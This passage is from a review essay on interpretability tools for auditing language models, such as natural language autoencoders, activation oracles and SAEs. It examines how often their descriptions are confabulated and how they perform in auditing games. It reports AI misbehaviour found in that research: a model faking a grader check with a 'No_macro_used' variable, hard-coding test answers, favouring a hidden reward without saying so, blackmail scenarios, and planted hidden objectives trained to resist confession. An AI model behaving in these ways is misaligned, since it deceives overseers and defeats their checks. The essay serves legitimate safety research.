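Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE does not reliably show which of two NLAs is more useful. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions reveal.

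### Why a false description can earn a high reward

The loss compares two lists of numbers without regard to what the text means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in readable English but don't make them true.

Suppose the verbalizer writes "a clerk named Martin refuses a refund" whenever a conversation is about deposits. The reconstructor sees that phrase only alongside such activations, so it learns to produce a deposit-like activation from it. The reconstruction error is small and the reward is high, even though the conversations include no such clerk or refusal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a good reconstruction shows that the text is sufficient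 to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only a little each time. The information therefore lies mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is little evidence that the descriptions are true, because a false claim stays false when it is paraphrased or translated. The FVE fell substantially when a rewrite removed contradictory claims from the descriptions. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so some false ones were probably helping the reconstructor.

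The warm start may teach the verbalizer to make up details. Claude wrote the training summaries from the whole text and often included quotations. The verbalizer has to produce the same summaries from the activation of the last token, which is unlikely to hold every quotation. It can learn to include specific details and guess the ones the activation doesn't hold.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that varied the warm start. One version used deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After full training on a small Qwen model, that NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as one with a normal warm start, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68 against 0.70. Only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had fallen from 21% during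 reinforcement learning. When the experimenters added the same irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning soon removed it, because words that never vary can't help to identify an activation, whereas false words that vary with the text can.

Lek and colleagues also show the opposite failure, in which a true description earns nothing. If the activation H and the reconstruction u both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2H·u. The best the reconstructor can do after reading z is therefore

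$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss is 2 with or without it. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true statement that halves the possibilities.

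### How much of the text is invented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. About 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but also named a source that the passage doesn't mention.

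Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, which is why Anthropic gives weight to repetition. Deleting a true claim from a description also made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true.

They expected that training might reduce confabulation, since true claims help the reconstructor more, but the rate stayed roughly flat. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models using the same recipe, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In the table, a claim counts against the tool if the source text contradicts it or doesn't support it. Flow-NLA is Lek and colleagues' own method.

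| Model under study | Released by Anthropic | Retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

One example is a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identifies the text as giving somebody's real name, but the names it gives are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

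Yet a description can be mostly false, sentence by sentence, and still tell a reader a lot about the text. A judge model that saw only these descriptions picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In a harder test, it answered questions about pairs of nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the description of the right text came to make the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as likely as the description of the other text did.

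The rates above probably overstate how often the tools are wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues check claims against the text before the activation, but an activation also encodes what the model expects to write next. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a carrot, and had it write the second, the NLA descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which then appeared at the end of the second. A check against the first line alone could mark the rabbit as unsupported. The rates also come from automated judges, and most of the models are small. But the names given to Jonn Hart are still plain errors, and nothing in the descriptions marks them as less reliable than the rest.

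Flow-NLA changes the reward by giving the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, which it has to remove. The description "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up" when the blurred activation lies between up and right. Flow-NLAs were about as useful as the others and made fewer unsupported claims, but more than 60% of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues don't claim that a better reconstruction reward guarantees true descriptions.

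All these figures concern claims that someone can check against a text. Anthropic notes that invented facts about a transcript are easy to catch this way, but that the tool could also invent claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify. Nobody has an error rate for claims about reasoning, and those are the ones an auditor would most want to use. Šekrst and Geld raise this problem with Anthropic's measure of whether Claude knows it is being evaluated. The measure falls when prompts are more realistic, so some internal state does track the difference. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could also be a response to artificial-sounding prompts, which would have changed in the same way.

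Checking whether a claim repeats across tokens is also a weaker safeguard against mistaken inferences than against names that the verbalizer makes up afresh for each token. If the verbalizer takes a spy-themed party and a wrong answer about a deposit as signs of deceit, it may do so at every token in the reply.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer or an oracle is a complete language model, so it can make inferences, whereas an SAE applies a simple operation to the activation and is presumably less able to add things that aren't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that a verbalizer could infer things beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that doesn't exist. In defence of NLAs, they speculate that a verbalizer, which sees only one activation, has less to reason from than a model that reads the whole transcript.

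*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tools that describe activations reveal more than the input text does. It used a benchmark from earlier studies, made up of factual questions such as which currency a country uses. A model trained with the LatentQA method answered from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and got 64% right on average. Llama also averaged 64% when given only the input text. When Llama instead answered from text that another trained model had reconstructed from the activations, it matched or beat the LatentQA model on four of the six types of question. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a tool reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

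In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. They then asked the activation reader about these facts when the input contained only questions about the person. The activation reader got the country right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes attached to each name. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and repeated the experiment, it was right only 3% of the time, because its answers had been based on the names. It got nothing right when the countries and foods were made up.

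Li and colleagues also reversed the set-up, teaching the made-up facts to the reader and not to the target model. A faithful reader should then have found none of these facts, but this one gave the right made-up answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so some of the reader's correct answers were lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target model.

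This evidence is strong against the tools that Li and colleagues tested, which were early ones used on models with about 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using oracles with more varied training, and got about 14% right for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for open models without oracle training. Their oracles had not been trained on activations from the models that had learned the facts, so some of the knowledge must have come from the activations. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning and graded the answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, more than the same model got by reading the full text, but only 1.26 with the last activation alone.

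Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five of their tests of what the descriptions reveal. Better evidence that NLAs reveal information beyond the input comes from steering with edited descriptions and from an audit of a model with a planted fault. However, the verbalizer in that audit began as a copy of the faulty model, so it already had some information about the fault before it read any activations.

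### What the descriptions leave out

An explainer can also be wrong by omission. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. Claude sometimes writes that the scenario looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted how often any of them mentioned being tested. The descriptions mentioned it less often than Claude's written responses did. A sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant sentence, but the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it either.

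NLAs take a lot of compute to run, which makes omissions more likely. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Somebody has to choose which parts to examine, and each NLA reads only one layer. Some information, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, may also be in a form that a model cannot put into words, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts would treat a missing explanation as clearing the model, which would be a mistake, judging by the blackmail test.

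### Writing examples instead of descriptions

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid some of these problems with a tool that writes example texts instead of descriptions. Given a direction, such as an activation or an SAE feature, it writes a text that should produce a similar activation in the target model. Anyone can run the target model on that text and measure the match, so the reward depends on the target model and not on a reconstructor that learns alongside the writer. When the tool wrote eight texts for each SAE feature, at least one activated the feature in 89% of cases.

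A judge model picked the right concept from ten options for 95.8% of 334 steering directions when it read eight of these texts, and for 92.8% when it read NLA output. But someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. When a language model did this for SAE features, its descriptions were worse than those it wrote from ordinary passages. The measurement shows that a text activates the direction, but any name a reader gives the direction can be wrong in the same ways as a label.

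## Is it enough to treat the output as a hypothesis?

Researchers who build activation explainers know that the output is often wrong, so they usually recommend using it only to generate hypotheses, where a false description wastes only the time it takes to refute it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this workflow for NLAs, with the hypotheses then tested by other methods that often take more resources. In the booking assistant example, a description of the assistant hiding the new refund terms would be a reason to edit the prompt and look up the venue's records, but it would not be a finding.

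Treating the output as a hypothesis works only if the auditor can test it. Even then, the tool adds little if the auditor would have thought of the same hypothesis without it.

### The Russian replies

The best example in favour of treating the output as a hypothesis is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian, and sometimes in Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that led to a Russian reply, the user's message mentioned vodka, which looks like the obvious trigger, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian at earlier tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

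They then counted how often the descriptions named each language in five conversations that each ended in a different language. The language the model would switch to appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it. The descriptions almost never named other foreign languages, so the tool was not mentioning languages at random.

Because these references started so early, the researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies, and they later found them. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it.

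The descriptions only had to be accurate enough to lead someone to check the training data. The malformed examples make the explanation likely, but retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

### Three more investigations

The same work includes an example closer to the question of whether an assistant is lying. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original question, and that the model drew on this early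 answer more strongly than on the tool's result.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but the attribution graph tests only where the number came from.

The second investigation used the rhyming couplet in which the NLA mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked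 only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

The third concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a problem but kept writing a different one. In one case it calculated that a triangle had an area of 24, repeatedly wrote 48, and complained that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic had described this behaviour in the system card, the safety report released with the model. It often occurred on problems where training had rewarded a wrong answer, in this case 48. An attribution graph and an activation oracle both supported the view that the model had memorised 48.

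Only two of these four investigations show an NLA producing a new hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues had already found in 2025, by another method, that an earlier Claude model plans its rhymes. For answer thrashing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they suspected the wrong labels before they ran the NLA.

### Leads that nothing can test

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses is sound "exactly where it is least needed". They use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and the dream counts neither for nor against it, provided that evidence comes later. Without an independent test, the hypothesis remains in the context of discovery.

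Explanations of ordinary behaviour can be tested. Šekrst and Geld's example of a good test is another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

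The behaviours that auditors most want to catch are harder to test. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in an evaluation. Researchers who plant a hidden goal in a model organism know the right answer, but an auditor of a commercial model does not. In one training transcript, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. Anyone can read the script and confirm that it contains a macro and that the variable is wrong, but the script cannot confirm the intention to fool a grader, which comes from the NLA descriptions.

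Partial tests are possible even here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions and steered the model with the difference, as they had with the rabbit. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random steering vector had less effect.

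Šekrst and Geld accept that the state the researchers altered influences the choice, but they question what that state is, as they do with evaluation awareness. It could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Steering is still good evidence for a verdict that the reward formula affected the answer, but it is not enough for a verdict that the model knowingly put the reward ahead of the user. For exploration, Šekrst and Geld think it may be enough to publish the tool's error rate and to separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. In an audit, they want the explanation to pass a test by intervention, such as steering, before it enters the record.

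Without an independent test, an auditor may not be able to rely on the tool to choose between similar explanations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this with one released NLA. The NLA's reconstructor turned each candidate description back into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one won. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a version of itself with a single claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points.

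Denamganaï counted the NLA's own description as the true one. Such descriptions usually contain some false claims, so this may have made the result less clear. But the altered claims were about the conversation itself, and such claims ought to be the easiest to judge. The experiment did not test claims about what the model was thinking.

Another way to justify trust is to build a track record. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, agree that interpretability tools are most needed where researchers have no other way to check the answer. They propose testing the tools on questions of the same form whose answers researchers can find out, such as why a model made a particular mistake. Success would be a reason to trust a tool somewhat more on questions that nobody can check, and failure would be a bad sign. In their own test of this kind, the tools gave no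 improvement. The approach also assumes that a tool that explains coding errors well will be good at detecting hidden motives, and the two tasks may have little in common.

### Could the auditor have guessed?

The defence also assumes that the tool gives auditors ideas they would otherwise lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led an activation oracle to the cause of the Russian replies. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether a language model without access to activations could guess that cause and the causes in the other three investigations.

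They described each behaviour without giving its cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 ten times each for their five best hypotheses. A newer model, Opus 4.8, judged where the published cause first appeared in each list. The table shows how many of the ten lists had it first and how many had it in the top three.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: top three |
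|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in training | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the calculator | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rhyming couplet | The model plans the rhyme before writing the line | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | The model memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

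In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the claim that the NLA found causes that were otherwise out of reach, including in the two investigations where the idea came from the tool.

The test is small, though, and favours the guessers in some ways. The four cases are published and have tidy explanations. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and may have unintentionally included the details that matter. Both models were trained before the NLA paper came out, so they cannot have memorised it, but Opus 4.5's training data may have included the earlier discovery that Claude plans its rhymes.

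A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 attempts to explain an unexpected behaviour approximately. If this prediction is correct, the main difficulty is choosing between explanations. When editing the prompt can settle the question, their automated system can run 5 to 15 such experiments on a behaviour for about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. But testing for causes in the training data, as in the Russian case, may require access that an outside auditor does not have.

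Auditors often have the hypothesis before they start. Anyone who runs a safety test already wonders whether the model has recognised it as a test. If the NLA's description then includes an evaluation, the auditor is using it as evidence for an idea she already had, so she can't defend relying on it by calling it only a lead.

### Finding what nobody has noticed

A language model can guess the cause of a behaviour only after somebody has noticed and described the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can still help when nobody has, either in scanning a large number of transcripts for unusual descriptions or in investigating an unfamiliar model with a hidden quirk. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may have that word in its activations during conversations that never mention it, so the word stands out in the tool's output.

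Developers already use NLAs for scanning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the output did not acknowledge this reasoning. Without the tool, the researchers would have had no visible behaviour to explain.

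*Position* makes a similar argument for SAEs. Its main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas. That result points in the opposite direction from the guessing test, probably because the task is different. Here the answer lay in a pattern across thousands of headlines, which a model cannot work out from a short description.

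A wrong label does little harm in the headline study, because the researchers can mark every headline for the concept and count the clicks without using the SAE again. The same method can help an audit. Another study in *Position* applied SAEs to the data used to train models on people's preferences, and found that toxic responses were often preferred. An auditor can confirm that by reading the responses, but can't similarly mark every transcript for whether the model had a hidden motive.

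How much the tool adds also depends on whether the auditor has a stronger model that can read the same text. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the author's age group, the historical period and the writer's native language, respectively. They worded the question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, so its activations contained information that it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text. An auditor with a model much stronger than the one under study may therefore not need the tool to find this information. When the model under study is among the strongest, a stronger one may not be available.

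### What a wrong lead costs

Scanning produces many false leads. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their check for evaluation awareness on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contained something important, and the tool caught all 10 but wrongly flagged the others at the same 4% rate. The auditor would have about 410 leads, and only one in 41 would be real.

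If a few prompt edits could settle each lead, automated investigations at about $1.90 each would cover all the leads for less than $800. A person spending half an hour on each lead would need about five weeks. Leads that no experiment can settle would accumulate, and someone would have to either dismiss or believe them.

A more serious problem is that a vivid but wrong explanation can draw attention away from the right one. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked the open model Gemma 3 27B what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing it. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions often mentioned naming famous streamers.

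An AI agent had to predict whether changing the default would matter. From the transcript alone, it gave a probability of 56%, which leaned toward the correct answer. After reading the descriptions, it lowered the probability to 32% because it now thought Gemma had picked a famous streamer. This false explanation was more interesting than the true one and fitted what the agent already knew about Twitch.

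NLA descriptions mislead some models more than others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made such predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.793 with transcripts alone to 0.654 with NLA descriptions, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost less than 0.01. None of these agents could edit the prompt to test a description, so the figures show the harm done when descriptions are used as untested evidence. An agent that could run the experiment would have discovered its mistake about xqc if it had thought to test the default setting.

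Even when every lead gets a fair test, anchoring can still do harm by influencing which lead an auditor tests first. In the calculator case, the descriptions supported both a harmless explanation, that the model had already done the sum, and an alarming one, that it was being deceptive. The researchers favoured the harmless one partly because the alarming references appeared at only one token. An auditor who searched thousands of descriptions for the word "deception" would have started with the alarming explanation and might have stopped there. An easy precaution is to have a language model list possible causes from the transcript before anyone reads the tool's output, and then to test those causes as well.

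## Do these tools help an automated auditor find planted faults?

It is easier to measure whether a tool's leads are useful when someone already knows what the fault is. In an auditing game, researchers train a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. If some auditors get a tool and others don't, the difference between their success rates is the tool's uplift.

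### Four human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up the best-known auditing game by giving a model dozens of odd habits with a single hidden cause. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, the model was first trained on documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the automated judges that score a language model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the cause of these habits, which is that the model does whatever it expects a reward model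 to score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found this hidden objective. The teams could run behavioural tests, use interpretability tools and analyse training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

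In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers say they built automated auditors because four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. An agent can start from the same blank state as many times as the researchers like, both with and without a tool.

Their agent solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to solving the game. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on others.

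The agents' success with SAEs also depended on the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, which included the documents about the invented paper, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, and an auditor with the training data could search that data directly.

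### Fifty-six faulty models

One game with one fault provides little evidence about tools in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 faults. The faults include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each fault in two ways, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

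Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only answers that kept the secret. The stronger version also used the model's own confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 faults, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the fault. Each set-up ran 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per set-up.

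| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | The auditor writes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not scaffolded | As above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
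| Petri | Another agent's test conversations with the target, with summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shows the target's answers with and without an "honesty" vector added to its activations | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that another language model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. None of the three best tools examines the internals of the target model.

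Five of the 13 set-ups used tools that read or change the target's activations: honesty steering, steering with a vector derived from confessions, SAE features, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into likely next words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the fault was planted | Concealment training | Change in success rate, average of the five tools |
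|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across the four groups, the average effect is about zero. Honesty steering lowers this average a lot. The other four tools together did about 3 points better than chat alone, while scaffolded text completion did more than 22 points better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that current tools such as activation oracles do not clearly help auditing agents.

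The tools did best on models that had learned their fault from documents, probably because those models had absorbed a written description that the tools could find. Scaffolded text completion, which lets the target write documents of its own, found the fault in 87% of runs on these models after the milder concealment training and in 83% after the stronger. Real faults are rarely described in 40,000 training documents. On models that had learned their fault from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, which are perhaps closer to a model that hides a fault well, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

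Interpretability tools could make a large difference on individual targets. One target was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With only chat, the agent found this fault in one run out of 16. When it was given SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked the target about AI policy and found the fault in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. It also found the fault in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling, which does not need access to the activations. This target is a favourable case because it was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools.

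### Right evidence, wrong conclusion

Before running agents, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the fault. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

Agents often don't make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents could prefill the target's answers, they often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding solves much of this problem because it takes these decisions away from the agent.

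A noisy tool can also draw agents away from more useful work. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. As a result, they scored 11 points lower than chat-only agents on the models that were easiest to audit. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as chat-only agents. In half of these runs, they anchored on the summaries, using their questions to test ideas such as self-preservation that chat-only agents almost never raised.

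The most important explanation for audits is that agents can fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE output included a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the fault, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hard-coded answers. Similarly, Petri's summaries of another target described its enthusiasm escalating during a conversation, which was exactly the planted fault, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. The descriptions were good enough in both cases, so better labels would not have helped.

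Haiku 4.5 was a small model when the benchmark came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between plain and scaffolded tools may narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent would presumably also draw better conclusions from the SAE features, but it might not need them.

### An audit without the training data

The most favourable result for activation explainers comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tested whether an agent could win the game of Marks and colleagues without the training data. Earlier successes had depended on that data, but an auditor outside the company may have no access to it, and some faults may not come from any identifiable part of it.

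The NLA and the SAE were trained on generic text that contained none of the planted documents. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could talk to the target, and in various set-ups it could also use the NLA, the SAE and a search of the training data. To win, its report had to show that the target knew its biases were a documented flaw of reward models.

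Anthropic reports that agents without the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE showed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

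The tools do seem to help, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Its success rate isn't comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the 2025 agent used a different model and different software and relied on the training data.

Several choices by the designers also made the game easier. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on this same organism had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs they trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Somebody auditing a new model would not know which layer to read. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that underperform on purpose, warns that when researchers already know which models are faulty, their success is weak evidence that a method would work when they don't know.

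The designers also found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and then used that version for all runs. The correction is reasonable, since the auditor's task is to find the cause by whatever route, but any effect it has will favor the tools that read internals.

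When the agents could search the training data, the NLA mattered less. Agents given only the early training data, which contained the invented paper, searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately. For them, the NLA was closer to a distraction. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and searched there. The NLA helped these agents connect an odd habit to the wider idea of reward-model bias, but it did not help agents find noticeably more of the habits themselves.

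### Are planted faults realistic?

All of these results assume that a planted fault resembles one that arises by itself. There is good evidence that some planted faults are unrealistically easy to find. In Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers took 33 model organisms and compared each one with the model it came from. They ran both on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fault, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

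$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{trained}}_j(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right)$$

Here **h**ⱼ(x) is the activation at token j of text x, and N is the number of texts. They translated this average difference into words and added it to the trained model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". With the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

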